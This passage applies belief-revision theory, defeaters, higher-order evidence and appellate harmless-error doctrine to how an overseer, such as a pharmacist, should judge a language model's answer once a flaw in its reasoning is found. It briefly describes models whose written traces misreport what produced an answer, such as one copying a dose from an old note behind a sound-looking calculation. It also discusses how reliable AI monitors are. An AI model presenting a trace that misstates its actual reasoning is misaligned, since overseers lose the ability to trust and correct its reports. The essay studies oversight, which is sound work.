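Harman's *Change in View* (1986) defended the coherence approach by arguing that people cannot keep track of all their reasons. According to Feldman's (1989) review of the book, the argument is that people generally forget what first convinced them of something, and they shouldn't try to remember, because it would clutter their minds with unneeded information. If they had to give up every belief whose original justification they could no longer recall, they would lose most of what they believe. Harman also pointed to experiments in which people kept beliefs after the evidence for them had been discredited.

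Harman instead proposes the principle of positive undermining, under which people should stop believing something when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good, but need not stop just because they have forgotten those reasons.

A pharmacist who has found the faulty conversion believes that the model's argument is bad. If that argument was their only reason for accepting 300 mg, Harman's principle and Doyle's system both require them to stop believing that the dose is right. The two approaches give different results for a pharmacist who checked the trace last month, approved the dose and then deleted the trace. A strict foundations view requires this pharmacist to drop the belief unless some other reason supports it, whereas Harman would let them keep it.

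Harman's principle also requires a report of an error to be reliable enough to justify believing that the reasoning is bad. Among the monitors tested on physics solutions, when qwen3-32b flagged a solution, there was only a 47% chance that it contained an error. An overseer with no other evidence isn't justified in believing that the reasoning is bad, so the principle does not apply. A flag from fable-5, which was correct 94% of the time, could justify that belief.

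Doyle replies that a truth maintenance system can accommodate this kind of conservatism. The reasoner can give each belief an extra justification, with an empty in-list and "this belief has been directly challenged" on the out-list. The belief then persists until someone challenges it directly. But finding a faulty conversion challenges the argument for 300 mg but not the dose itself, so Doyle's version would leave the dose IN. To match positive undermining, the out-list would also need an entry for "the reasons for this belief are no good".

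Gärdenfors objected to the foundations approach because tracking reasons takes a great deal of effort and people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle answered that the coherence approach takes about as much work, since someone has to update an entrenchment ordering whenever the reasons change if it is to capture what depends on what. When justifications have no out-lists, Doyle's system can update its beliefs in time that grows at most with the cube of their number. The assumption that justifications seldom have to be withdrawn also fits AI models poorly. Of the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues marked, 107 contained an error, so an overseer of such work would often have to withdraw justifications.

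Feldman's answer, unlike Harman's, is that people can acquire a new justification after losing the old one. For example, Feldman no longer remembers how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knows that his beliefs about prominent politicians are usually right and that nobody has corrected him lately. This knowledge supports the belief now. By contrast, a belief that next Sunday will be sunny is unjustified if the person has neither a forecast nor a record of being right about such things, even if nothing has undermined the belief.

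On this view, the pharmacist who deleted the trace may keep the 300 mg answer if the model has a good record on doses of this kind, but not if nobody knows its record. The pharmacist who found an error may also rely on the model's record, as long as they use the one that applies to their case.

### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock developed the terms for this problem. A defeasible reason justifies a conclusion unless other information defeats it. *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, by Pollock and Gillies, distinguishes two kinds of defeater. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think it is not red. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the object's looking red shows that it is red, such as the discovery that red lights are shining on it. The lights are not evidence that the object is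 some other colour, because red things also look red under red light.

The faulty conversion undercuts the model's argument for 300 mg. If the pharmacist redid the calculation correctly and got 400 mg, that result would be a rebutting defeater. Pollock and Gillies argue that AGM cannot handle such differences because it represents only beliefs and their logical relations, not the arguments that led to those beliefs.

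Their account also shows which accuracy rate an overseer should use. In one example, 95% of people with spotted fingers have a certain disease, but only 5% of those without a fever do. Boris has spotted fingers and no fever, so the more specific 5% figure undercuts the inference from the 95% figure. Similarly, Nemotron 3 Super was right on 80% of its attempts at the AIME 2026 problems, but on only 58% of those in which the AI jury found a defect. Once the jury has found a defect in a trace, the overseer can no longer rely on the 80% figure.

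Defeaters can themselves be defeated. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* describes an object called Fred that first looks red and later looks blue, which suggests that it has changed colour. But the observer has learned in the meantime that they are wearing blue-tinted glasses. This undercuts the inference that Fred is now blue and restores the earlier conclusion that Fred is red. Similarly, a monitor's report of an error undercuts the model's argument, but if the overseer checks the step and finds that the monitor was wrong, the argument regains its force.

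Suppose instead that the model sees the report and objects that the monitor has misread the step. If the overseer has no other evidence, each one's claim now undercuts the other's. Pollock's program, OSCAR, considers every consistent way of labelling the arguments "defeated" or "undefeated", and accepts an argument only if it is undefeated in all of them. Here there are two labellings, one in which only the monitor's argument is undefeated and one in which only the model's is. OSCAR therefore accepts neither argument, and the overseer should rely on neither until they have checked the step.

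### Degrees of belief

So far a belief has been either in or out. Falkenhainer (1986), in *Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System*, replaces these labels with a pair of numbers from 0 to 1, for the support in favour of a claim and the support against it. Each source adds its own support, and the program can subtract that support again if the source fails. When two independent sources favour a claim with strengths a and c and nothing counts against it, their combined support is:

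1 − (1 − a)(1 − c)

If the model's calculation supports 300 mg with a strength of 0.8 and the old note supports it with 0.5, Falkenhainer's rule gives a total of 0.9, which drops to 0.5 if the calculation fails. For Pollock and Gillies, an argument is only as strong as its weakest link, and a conclusion is only as strong as its best undefeated argument. On their rule, support for the dose starts at 0.8 and also drops to 0.5. If the note fails instead, Falkenhainer's total falls to 0.8, while Pollock and Gillies's figure stays at 0.8.

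Adding up support makes it more important to know which reasons are independent. Suppose the program has recorded that A supports B and that B supports C, and someone then enters a direct link from A to C. Belief in C rises, although the link adds no new evidence. Circular support causes the same problem, because a belief can gain strength from its own consequences, so the program signals an error if it finds a loop. An overseer should be just as careful with a trace in which the AI repeats its argument in other words and presents the repetition as a check.

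However, subtracting a failed reason only returns the overseer to the confidence they would have had without it, and leaves out what they learned from finding the error. In the physics data, that confidence was 65%, but finding an error should lower it to 22%. In Pollock's terms, the error undercuts the argument and also provides a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the conclusion is false. The strength of that defeater depends on the model's record.

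Falkenhainer's program can represent the error as new evidence against the claim. Suppose the calculation has failed, the remaining evidence supports the 300 mg dose with a strength of 0.5, and the overseer counts the error as evidence against the dose with a strength of 0.4. The program's rule for combining conflicting evidence then gives about 0.38 for the dose and 0.25 against it. An overseer who only deleted the faulty calculation would stay at 0.5 and be too confident.

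### A trace may not be a dependency record

These methods need an accurate record of which conclusions depend on which reasons. In a truth maintenance system, the reasoner supplies this record as it works. De Kleer's design assumes that the reasoner passes every inference to a separate record-keeping component, which determines what to believe from those records alone. If the records show that the conclusion about the dose depends on the scale reading, withdrawing the reading also withdraws that conclusion, unless another justification supports it.

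A language model's trace comes with no such guarantee. In one cell of the first section's table, the model writes out a sound calculation but copies 300 mg from the old note. A label built from that trace would be {scale, guideline}, which would wrongly suggest that the model's answer depends on the scale reading and not on the note. Real traces can also misreport what led to an answer.

Doyle draws a related distinction for conventional programs, which may record their reasons without using them to revise beliefs or making them available when they report their reasons. Doyle's 1979 program used its recorded reasons every time it updated a belief, but an overseer of a language model usually has only the reported reasons.

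Software around the model could keep a partial record of what each answer depends on. Almeida and Casals argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough for developers to build it into working agents. A program that runs an AI agent could log which file or calculation tool supplied each figure, and flag every answer whose inputs included a figure from a source that later proves wrong. The log would show which inputs the model had, but not which ones it used.

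The theories apply more directly to the overseer's own beliefs. A pharmacist can list their reasons for accepting 300 mg. If one of them is that the written calculation is sound, an error in the calculation removes that reason, no matter how the model reached its answer. It is harder to know whether the remaining reasons are independent. If the model copied the dose from the old note without mentioning the note, the pharmacist may count the model's answer and the note as two reasons when there is only one. A pharmacist who does this will keep the dose even when the note turns out to be wrong, because the model gave the same dose.

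## Can an answer deserve belief when the argument given for it fails?

Two pharmacists may accept a model's answer of 300 mg for different reasons. One follows the calculation and finds it convincing. The other skims it and accepts the dose because the model is nearly always right about children's doses. If the calculation turns out to be wrong, the first pharmacist loses their reason for accepting the dose. The second still has the model's record as evidence, but must decide how much this error weakens it.

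### Arguments and authority

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a delinquent fourteen-year-old, who each make a surprising claim about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener should trust Barry far more. But if both then give equally good technical arguments, and the listener understands them and finds that the references check out, Barry has at most a small advantage.

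Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In the same way, if a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. Once a listener knows the argument, the expert's belief adds nothing:

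P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

A comment on *Argument Screens Off Authority* objects that one could equally well argue that authority makes the evidence irrelevant. The causal order rules this out, because the truth influences the argument, which in turn influences the expert's belief. A listener who already knows what the expert believes can therefore still learn something from the argument.

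The equation holds only if the listener can judge the argument and the argument includes everything that led the speaker to the claim. Another commenter pointed out that people often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky also gives authority a little weight in practice, because an expert is more likely to know of any counterevidence and because judging a step in an argument can require intuitions that take decades of experience to develop.

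If the argument is flawed, the speaker's authority can support the claim only if the speaker had other reasons for believing it. Otherwise, the listener should return to roughly what they thought before the speaker said anything. In that case, the speaker's credentials may even count against the claim, since if a leading geologist can find only a bad argument for it, there may not be a good one.

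Now suppose that dew also makes the pavement slippery at night, so nightfall matters even when the sprinkler is off. Similarly, a geologist may recognise a rock on sight and then give a muddled reason for the identification. Long experience still supports the identification, although the muddled reason is some evidence that the geologist is unreliable about rocks of this kind. The listener therefore needs to know how often the geologist is right when the stated reason is wrong. The three models in the physics study were right in 22% of the cases where their stated reasoning was wrong.

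### Knowledge that seems to rest on a false step

Philosophers traditionally held that nobody can know something by inferring it from a falsehood. One reason is that such conclusions are often true only by luck. Suppose someone sees what looks like a dog in a yard and concludes that an animal is in the yard. The dog is a toy, but a squirrel is hiding behind a bush there. The conclusion is true and the person had a good reason for it, but they did not know it. Philosophers call this a Gettier case.

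In 2005 Ted Warfield published apparent counterexamples to the traditional rule. Ball and Blome-Tillmann's *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood* quotes one in which a speaker counts 53 people at a talk and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. There are really 52, because the speaker double-counted one person who changed seats. The speaker still seems to know that there are enough handouts. In 2008 Peter Klein added an example in which a man remembers his secretary telling him on Friday that he has an appointment on Monday. She actually told him on Thursday, but he still seems to know that he has the appointment.

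In both examples, a truth close to the false belief supports the same conclusion. There are about 53 people in the room, and the secretary did mention the appointment. Klein used this feature to define a "useful falsehood", and *Revisiting knowledge from Falsehood* (Rodrigues, 2017) sets out and criticises his definition. The false belief must be justified, support the conclusion and cause the person to draw it. It must also entail a truth that supports the conclusion, and the person's evidence for the false belief must support that truth as well. For Klein, it is enough that a sound argument for the conclusion exists, even if the person didn't use it or think of the truth it relies on.

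Ball and Blome-Tillmann accept that the speaker knows there are enough handouts, but deny that this knowledge comes from the false count. They imagine someone who has counted the audience fifteen times telling the speaker there are certainly not 53 people. The speaker would not start to worry about the handouts, so Ball and Blome-Tillmann conclude that the speaker was relying all along on an unspoken belief that there were roughly 53.

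Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, uses a similar test. A false belief is essential to someone's knowledge if they would no longer know the conclusion without it. In another of Warfield's cases, a man's watch reads 2:58 when the time is 2:56, and he concludes that he is not late for a meeting at 7. Montminy supposes that the man has just woken from a nap indoors and has only the watch to go by. If he has reason to think the watch is never far wrong, he knows he isn't late, and his false belief that it is exactly 2:58 is harmless. But if the watch sets itself by radio and he doesn't know what happens when the signal fails, learning that it is not exactly 2:58 would leave him with no idea of the time. In that case, Montminy argues, he never knew that he was not late.

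Warfield had anticipated this kind of reply and objected that nearby truths are too easy to find. In the yard example, "there is a dog or a squirrel" is true, follows from the false belief that there is a dog, and supports the conclusion that there is an animal. Montminy answers that the person must know the nearby truth. The man with the ordinary watch knows that it is about 3 o'clock, but someone whose only evidence is a toy dog does not know that there is a dog or a squirrel.

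Rodrigues objects to Klein's use of the nearby truth. If the speaker already believes there are roughly 53 people, the exact count is unnecessary. If the speaker has never considered the rough figure, it is hard to see how that figure could be part of the inference. Rodrigues also doubts that the false belief needs to be close to the truth. In another of Klein's examples, a girl's parents tell her that Santa will put presents under the tree, and she concludes that there will be presents on Christmas morning. A world with Santa is very unlike ours, but she still seems to know her conclusion, because she has good evidence that someone will put presents there.

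Critics of Klein also disagree about what the speaker relies on instead of the false count. Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, doubt that people hold unspoken approximate beliefs. They suggest that the speaker reasons from the facts that the count came to 53 and that counts like this are accurate to within about five. Anyone who knows both facts can draw the same conclusion, even if someone else did the counting. A pharmacist could treat the model's slip in the same way. Dividing pounds by 2 instead of 2.2 makes the weight 10% too high, so the 330 mg that the model calculated before rounding corresponds to a true figure of 300 mg.

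It is different when a conclusion survives only because two mistakes happen to offset each other. In a case from Ball and Blome-Tillmann, Bill reads that the average low in Toronto in March is −5 °C and tries to convert this to Fahrenheit. He misremembers the formula, which would have given him 49 °F, but he also mistypes the numbers, gets 18 °F and packs his winter coat. He is right to pack it, but he doesn't know that he will need it, because if he had made only the first mistake, he would have left it at home. Ball and Blome-Tillmann also make a harmless error of their own. They give the correct conversion as 15 °F when it is 23 °F, but that is also cold enough for a coat, so their point still holds.

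Unlike Bill's error, some errors cancel out without luck. For example, a wrong factor that appears in both the numerator and denominator of a fraction cancels whatever its value. The important question is whether the conclusion would have survived other mistakes that the person could easily have made.

### Having good reasons and believing for them

A distinction between two kinds of justification underlies this dispute. People have propositional justification for a claim if they have good enough reasons to believe it, whether or not they believe it for those reasons. Their belief also has doxastic justification if they hold it because of those reasons. A juror who has heard overwhelming evidence of guilt has propositional justification for believing the defendant guilty. If she believes it only because she dislikes his face, her belief lacks doxastic justification, even though the evidence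 supports it.

Klein requires only that the nearby truth provide propositional justification. Ball and Blome-Tillmann require more, holding that the speaker knows there are enough handouts only if that belief is actually based on the rough figure.

A belief's basis can change while the belief stays the same. Montminy describes someone who infers from the poor odds that their lottery ticket lost, and who later hears the result. They now know that it lost, although they formed the belief before hearing the result. Likewise, someone whose argument has failed can come to know its conclusion through a better one. But their belief must now be based on the new argument, and it isn't if they would have kept the belief whatever they found.

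### Doubting one's own reasoning

A person can have grounds to suspect a mistake in their reasoning without having found one. Philosophers call such grounds higher-order evidence because they concern how well the person has reasoned, whereas first-order evidence bears directly on the question the person is trying to answer.

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a volunteer who solves a simple logic puzzle, concluding that Ferdinand is not a bull because all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. The experimenters then reveal that they put a drug in the volunteer's coffee that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, while feeling normal. This volunteer happens to be immune, and the reasoning was flawless. Christensen argues that the volunteer should still become much less confident. If the question had been about the dose for a critically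 ill patient, it would be wrong to write the prescription without asking someone else to confirm the answer.

To become less confident, the volunteer has to set aside, or "bracket", reasons that are in fact conclusive. Otherwise the volunteer could argue, "My answer is plainly right, so I must be immune." People affected by the drug would find this argument just as convincing. Christensen thinks this bracketing distinguishes higher-order evidence from an ordinary undercutting defeater. If jurors learn that a murder suspect has an identical twin, they can still give all their evidence its full weight, but it no longer singles out the suspect. The volunteer, by contrast, cannot give full weight to evidence that still supports the original answer.

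Christensen found that some people thought confidence should fall to 20%, some thought it should not fall at all, and others chose something in between. The Calibration Rule supports the lowest figure because it sets a person's confidence in a conclusion equal to the reliability they would have expected of themselves beforehand.

Critics object that the evidence for the conclusion is just as strong as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the debate with Aisha, a pilot who calculates from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her calculation is correct, and the readings make her conclusion 99% likely. She then notices that she is flying so high that she may be short of oxygen. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time, and they don't notice that anything is wrong. Under the Calibration Rule, her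 confidence should drop to 50%, although her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel she has.

Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Higher‐Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat*, argues that Aisha's evidence about her altitude does not defeat her belief about the fuel. If it did, a second rule would have to override the rule that people should believe what their evidence supports. Doubts about the second rule could then defeat that rule too, and so on without end. Declaring some rule immune to doubt would stop the regress, but then the original rule might as well be the immune one. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, Aisha should believe that she has enough fuel and also believe that her evidence may well not support this. Sophie Horowitz replies that a pilot who reasoned this way on many flights could count each of her conclusions as correct, and so "discover" that thin air had never affected her.

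Others would have Aisha dismiss the doubt, which seems reckless if she has passengers on board. Thomas Kelly has a different worry, that bracketing seems to make rationality too easy, because someone who reasoned badly can set their reasoning aside and end up as confident as someone who reasoned well. Christensen answers that the person who did every step properly is still more rational. He also concedes that if Aisha lowers her confidence, she fails to believe what her evidence supports. In his view, she has no fully rational option, and lowering her confidence is the best one available.

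Paul Silva offers a way to reconcile the two sides. On his view, Aisha has good reasons to believe that she has enough fuel, but she cannot justifiably hold that belief while she has grounds to distrust her own thinking. She has propositional but not doxastic justification. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, instead argues that words such as "ought" refer to different things in different contexts, so each side's answer can be true in some contexts.

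Both the volunteer and Aisha reasoned correctly. If Aisha had made a mistake, her critics and defenders would have less to argue about. Suppose her calculation was wrong, but a correct one from the same readings would also show that she has enough fuel. Her evidence would support her conclusion, but her belief would rest on the bad calculation. Even someone who thinks her altitude is irrelevant could then tell her to redo the calculation.

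Higher-order evidence also affects people differently. Learning about the drug gives the volunteer a reason to doubt their answer, but it gives no such reason to a friend who solved the same puzzle without drinking the coffee. Similarly, a pharmacist who has independently worked out 300 mg has no reason to distrust their own calculation because of the model's error. For a pharmacist who relied on the model's record, the error is ordinary evidence about a source, like learning that a laboratory instrument is miscalibrated. But a pharmacist who checked the model's calculation and approved it also learns something about their own reasoning. They missed an error, so they should be less sure of their other checks that day, including any new argument they find for keeping the dose.

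## How do appeal courts decide whether an error changed the outcome?

Appeal courts have long faced a version of the overseer's problem. When they find that something went wrong at a trial where a jury convicted someone, they must decide whether the conviction can stand. A mistake that does not justify overturning the decision is called a harmless error. American judges have spent decades working out how to recognise harmless errors, and they still disagree about which question to ask.

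### Why courts stopped reversing for every error

English judges once upheld convictions despite trial errors if they thought the jury had reached the right result on enough evidence, as Field (1976) notes in *Assessing the Harmlessness of Federal Constitutional Error*. Later judges read an 1835 case, *Crease v. Barrett*, as requiring a reversal for any error, however trivial. English law did not allow a second trial after a reversal, so a technical error could permanently free a guilty defendant. Parliament passed laws against reversing for trivial errors in 1873 and 1907, but judges largely continued to do it, according to Wetmore (2026) in *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts’ Integrity*.

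American courts reversed just as readily, but they could order a retrial, so defence lawyers had a reason to provoke errors in case they lost. Looking back in 1946, the Supreme Court wrote that in many places the criminal trial had become "a game for sowing reversible error in the record". In 1919 Congress told federal courts to ignore technical errors that did not affect the parties' "substantial rights", but according to Wetmore, courts kept reversing at a high rate for another twenty years.

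### Standards and burdens of proof

The Supreme Court first explained how to apply the 1919 law in *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946). The prosecution had charged the defendants with a single conspiracy, but its evidence showed at least eight separate ones that shared a central figure. The Court decided that this mismatch could have influenced the jury, so it ordered a new trial.

In *Chapman v. California* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter standard for breaches of the Constitution. Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale stood trial in California for robbing, kidnapping and murdering a bartender, and neither testified. The prosecutor repeatedly told the jury to hold their silence against them, a practice the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional soon afterwards. California's highest court upheld the convictions anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to require reversal for every constitutional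 error, but it overturned these convictions. The evidence was reasonably strong, but fair-minded jurors might have acquitted the pair without the prosecutor's comments.

*Brecht v. Abrahamson* (1993) concerned habeas corpus, a procedure in which a prisoner who has lost in the state courts asks a federal court to review the conviction. The Supreme Court decided that federal judges in these cases should use the more lenient *Kotteakos* standard, even for constitutional errors. The same error can therefore overturn a conviction on direct appeal, the first round of appeals, but count as harmless in a later federal review.

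The table lists the main standards, starting with the one under which it is hardest to call an error harmless.

| Standard | Where it applies | Question for the court | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chapman* | Constitutional errors on direct appeal | Is it clear beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict? | The prosecution |
| *Kotteakos* | Other errors in federal trials | Did the error have a "substantial and injurious effect or influence" on the verdict? | The prosecution |
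| *Brecht* | Constitutional errors in federal review of state convictions | The same question as in *Kotteakos* | The prosecution, if the judge is left in grave doubt |
| Plain error | Errors in federal trials that nobody objected to at the time | Was the error obvious, did it affect substantial rights, and did it seriously damage the fairness, integrity or reputation of the proceedings? | The defendant |

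The burden of proof matters most when a court cannot tell whether an error changed the outcome. In *Chapman*, the Court placed the burden on whoever benefited from the error. The plain-error rule moves it to the defendant, which gives lawyers a reason to object while the trial judge can still correct the mistake. States set their own standards for breaches of state law, and Wetmore notes that Connecticut's rule also puts the burden on the defendant.

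In civil cases, the person who challenges a decision normally has to show that the error was harmful. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the Department of Veterans Affairs had not properly told veterans what evidence their benefit claims needed. A lower court had required the department to prove that such failures were harmless. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and required the veterans to show that the failures had hurt their claims.

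Wetmore reports that scholars have seen little difference in how judges apply these standards in practice.

### Reviewing the verdict or reviewing guilt

None of these standards settles how a court should establish that an error was harmless. Edwards (1995) distinguishes two approaches in *To Err Is Human, but Not Always Harmless*. Judges using the effect-on-the-verdict approach ask whether the error influenced the jury. Judges using the guilt-based approach set aside the tainted evidence and ask whether the rest shows that the defendant is guilty.

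The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993) contains the best-known statement of the first approach. A court should ask whether the verdict the jury actually gave was "surely unattributable to the error", rather than whether a jury would surely have convicted without the error. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, reasoned that judges who imagine the verdict of an error-free trial are supplying a verdict no jury reached, and that the Constitution reserves verdicts for juries.

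Six years later, a majority of the justices moved towards the second approach. Ellis Neder, a Florida property developer, had left more than $5 million of income off his tax returns. The offence requires a false statement that is "material", meaning capable of influencing the tax authorities. The trial judge decided that point himself and told the jurors they need not consider it. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless ruled this error harmless. Neder had not disputed that the omission was material, the evidence on that point was overwhelming, and a rational jury would clearly have convicted him if asked to decide it. The majority added that a court should not call such an error harmless if the defendant contests the point kept from the jury and offers evidence that could support a different finding.

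In a dissent joined by two other justices, Scalia argued that the majority had reviewed the defendant's guilt instead of the jury's verdict. He compared this to a husband ordering for his wife in a restaurant, where the choice is his however well he knows her tastes. But suppose she orders and leaves the table, and the waiter tells the husband that a side dish has changed. If he says to keep the order, it is still hers, even if he has misjudged what she would want.

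A hypothetical burglary case shows how the two approaches can give opposite results. The police question Dana without the lawyer she asked for, and she confesses. The judge wrongly lets the jury hear the confession. The jury also hears that her fingerprints were on the safe and that officers found the stolen cash in her flat, still in the shop's labelled bags. After two days of deliberation, the jurors ask to hear the confession again, and ten minutes later they convict her. Under *Sullivan*, Dana should get a new trial, because a court can't be sure that the verdict wasn't due to the confession. Under the approach in *Neder*, her conviction stands, because any rational jury would have convicted her on the fingerprints and the cash alone.

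Field points out that the tests can also diverge the other way. Suppose Dana told the police only where she went to school, and the other evidence was thin. Her statement cannot have swayed the jury, but a court that looked only at the other evidence could not call it overwhelming. Field doubts that any court would reverse such a conviction, so in practice the guilt-based test gives courts an additional way to uphold convictions.

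Field would limit that additional way to evidence that only repeats what the jury properly heard. One possible example is *Milton v. Wainwright* (1972), in which a police officer posed as a prisoner and got Milton to describe his crime. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the jury had also heard three full confessions Milton had made earlier. The Court referred to overwhelming evidence, but Field notes that the repetition could also explain the result.

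The same two questions apply to the model's 300 mg dose. A pharmacist can ask whether the answer was surely unattributable to the faulty conversion, which depends on whether the model actually used that step to reach it. Or the pharmacist can ask whether the child's weight and the guideline support 300 mg anyway. The second question is enough if the pharmacist can work out the dose, but then the model's answer adds nothing. The first question matters when the overseer can't independently check the answer and must decide how far to trust the model.

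Courts have little evidence about what influenced a jury, because juries normally announce a verdict without giving reasons. Chief Justice Rehnquist observed in a separate opinion in *Sullivan* that no judge can know for certain which factors led to a verdict. Wetmore discusses a proposal that jurors fill in forms after the trial about how much the disputed evidence mattered to them. Their answers could be unfaithful in the same way as a model's stated reasoning.

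### Errors that void a decision whatever their effect

Courts reverse for a small class of errors without asking whether they affected the outcome. *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) divided constitutional errors into two groups. Trial errors occur while the lawyers present the case to the jury, so a court can weigh them against the other evidence. Structural errors are defects in the framework of the trial, such as a biased judge or the denial of a lawyer, and courts reverse for these automatically.

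The Court has changed its view of which errors can be harmless. In *Chapman*, it cited a coerced-confession case as an example of an error that could never be harmless. In *Fulminante*, it reclassified the use of coerced confessions as a trial error, which can be harmless, although it found that the error in that case was not.

*Sullivan* itself involved a structural error. The trial judge had given the jury a defective definition of reasonable doubt, so the jurors never validly found the defendant guilty beyond a reasonable doubt. An appeal court therefore had no valid verdict to check for the error's influence. However strong the evidence, it could conclude only that some other jury would have convicted.

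Wetmore sets out the three justifications for this category that the Supreme Court gave in *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017):

- The effect of the error may be too hard to measure. If a judge wrongly prevents a defendant from hiring a particular lawyer, nobody can know how that lawyer would have run the case.
- The right may protect something other than an accurate verdict. Defendants may represent themselves, for instance, even if they do it badly.
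- The error may always make the trial fundamentally unfair, as when a court denies a lawyer to someone who cannot afford one.

Even a structural error does not guarantee a reversal, because the defendant must still meet the plain-error test if nobody objected at trial. Courts can also reverse a conviction without any structural error if several mistakes, each harmless alone, together made the trial unfair.

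### Harmless-error rulings against innocent people

Guilt-based review relies on judges being able to tell who is guilty. Wetmore examines how well they do this, using figures from law professor Brandon Garrett's 2008 study of 200 people later cleared by DNA testing. Of these people, 133 had written appeal decisions. Courts had ruled an error harmless in 32% of those 133 cases. In 16%, a court agreed with the defendant's complaint but still refused relief because it considered the error harmless.

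Courts rule errors harmless in many appeals, so these figures need a comparison. Garrett's data include a comparison group of 121 people convicted of the same crimes in the same states, none of whom had DNA testing after their convictions. The figures for this group are lower, at 26% and 11%, though Wetmore mistakenly attributes them to the 200 exonerees. Courts therefore ruled errors harmless slightly more often for people now known to be innocent than for similar defendants. Judges called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming" about as often in both groups, in 10% of the exonerees' cases and 8% of the others.

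The difference between 32% and 26% could easily be due to chance. The exonerees also included people sentenced to death, who may have had more appeals and so more opportunities for such a ruling. But if judges were good at recognising guilt, these rulings should have been clearly rarer among the innocent. Treating the comparison group as guilty gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.8 (26% divided by 32%), so a harmless-error ruling was no evidence of guilt in these cases. Some people in the comparison group may have been innocent, which would make the groups look more alike than guilty and innocent defendants are.

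Ron Williamson's case shows how much judges can differ about the strength of the same evidence. An Oklahoma court upheld his murder conviction in 1991, finding that the other evidence outweighed errors in the trial. That evidence included his account of a dream, which prosecutors had presented as a confession. A federal judge later thought the case against him was weak and ordered a new trial. In 1999, before he was retried, DNA testing cleared Williamson and identified a key prosecution witness as the killer.

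An Idaho appeals court agreed that the police had obtained some of Christopher Tapp's statements unlawfully but ruled the error harmless, partly because he had repeated his admissions in other interviews. Those admissions were not independent of the error, because the police had given him details of the crime over a series of long interrogations. In 2019, genetic genealogy led investigators to the real killer, who confessed.

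Wetmore argues that courts often miss this kind of contamination. Witnesses who know a suspect has confessed may be more likely to identify that person, and a court that discards the confession may still count the identification as independent evidence. An overseer makes the same mistake if they delete a wrong figure from a model's trace but still rely on a later "check" that used it.

The exonerations are better evidence against guilt-based review than against effect-on-the-verdict review, because the error that the appeal court considered may not have caused the wrongful conviction. James Tillman challenged on appeal the judge's instructions to the jury about the victim's identification of him. Connecticut's supreme court ruled that any error in the instructions would not have changed the outcome, and DNA testing cleared him in 2006. Wetmore concludes that the errors at the trial contributed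 to his conviction. But the jury may have believed the victim's mistaken identification whatever the judge told them. If so, the court was right that better instructions would not have changed the verdict, even though Tillman was innocent.

The figures also cannot show what share of all harmless-error rulings leave an innocent person in prison. DNA testing can prove innocence only where the culprit left biological material and someone preserved it, so most of the cases counted are rapes and murders.

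### The defence from finality and cost

A retrial is expensive, and it may be less accurate than the first trial if witnesses have died or forgotten what they saw. In *Brecht*, the Supreme Court cited the difficulty of retrying old cases, the importance of finality, and respect for the state courts that had already reviewed the conviction. A retrial can also fail to address the error. In *Neder*, the majority noted that the defendant had not offered any new evidence on whether his omission was material, so a second jury would have focused on other issues that the first had already decided properly.

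Making it harder to call errors harmless could also make judges less willing to find errors at all. Wetmore, who wants courts to take more account of the known causes of wrongful convictions, acknowledges this risk. Similarly, if a hospital withheld every dose with a slip in its calculation, busy pharmacists might learn not to report small slips. Wetmore suggests hearings at which the defence could challenge the reliability of the remaining evidence, as a compromise between upholding a conviction and holding a full retrial.

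The argument from cost is much weaker for AI answers. Recalculating a dose takes minutes, and no witness has to remember anything.

### A threshold for AI errors in criminal cases

Judges can assess an error's effect only if they notice the error and understand it. Aidid (2026), in *Harmless AI Error*, argues that AI in criminal proceedings makes both harder. AI systems process information so differently from people that their mistakes can be hard to anticipate or even detect. A language model, for example, turns words into numbers and back.

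Aidid proposes an "AI error threshold" under which arbitrary errors would get stricter scrutiny, similar to the treatment of structural errors, and other errors would get ordinary harmless-error review. As an invented example, suppose a face-recognition program names the wrong person because the photograph is blurred. A judge can understand that mistake and consider how much the match influenced the jury. Now suppose the program names a different person whenever someone renames the image file. Its output then has no sensible connection with the face, and the judge has no basis for guessing what else it got wrong.

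The case for stricter review is strongest when an arbitrary output shaped an investigation in ways that nobody can now trace, which resembles the first justification in *Weaver*. Arbitrariness alone is a weaker reason. If the program's match placed Dana at the shop and she admits she was there, the match did no harm, however the program produced it. A court would also have to find out that the output was arbitrary, which could require testing the program as well as reading the trial record.

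### How far the comparison with AI answers goes

The legal rules about burdens of proof transfer well to AI oversight. An overseer often cannot tell whether a flaw affected an answer, so they need a default, which should depend on whether it would be worse to keep a wrong answer or reject a right one. If the answer concerns a drug with a narrow safety margin, a hospital could follow *Chapman* and reject it unless someone shows that the flaw made no difference. If the choice is between two equally safe brands, the hospital could keep the answer unless someone shows that the flaw mattered.

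The idea of cumulative error is also useful. If a reviewer finds ten small slips in a trace, and none could have changed the answer alone, they might still have changed it together.

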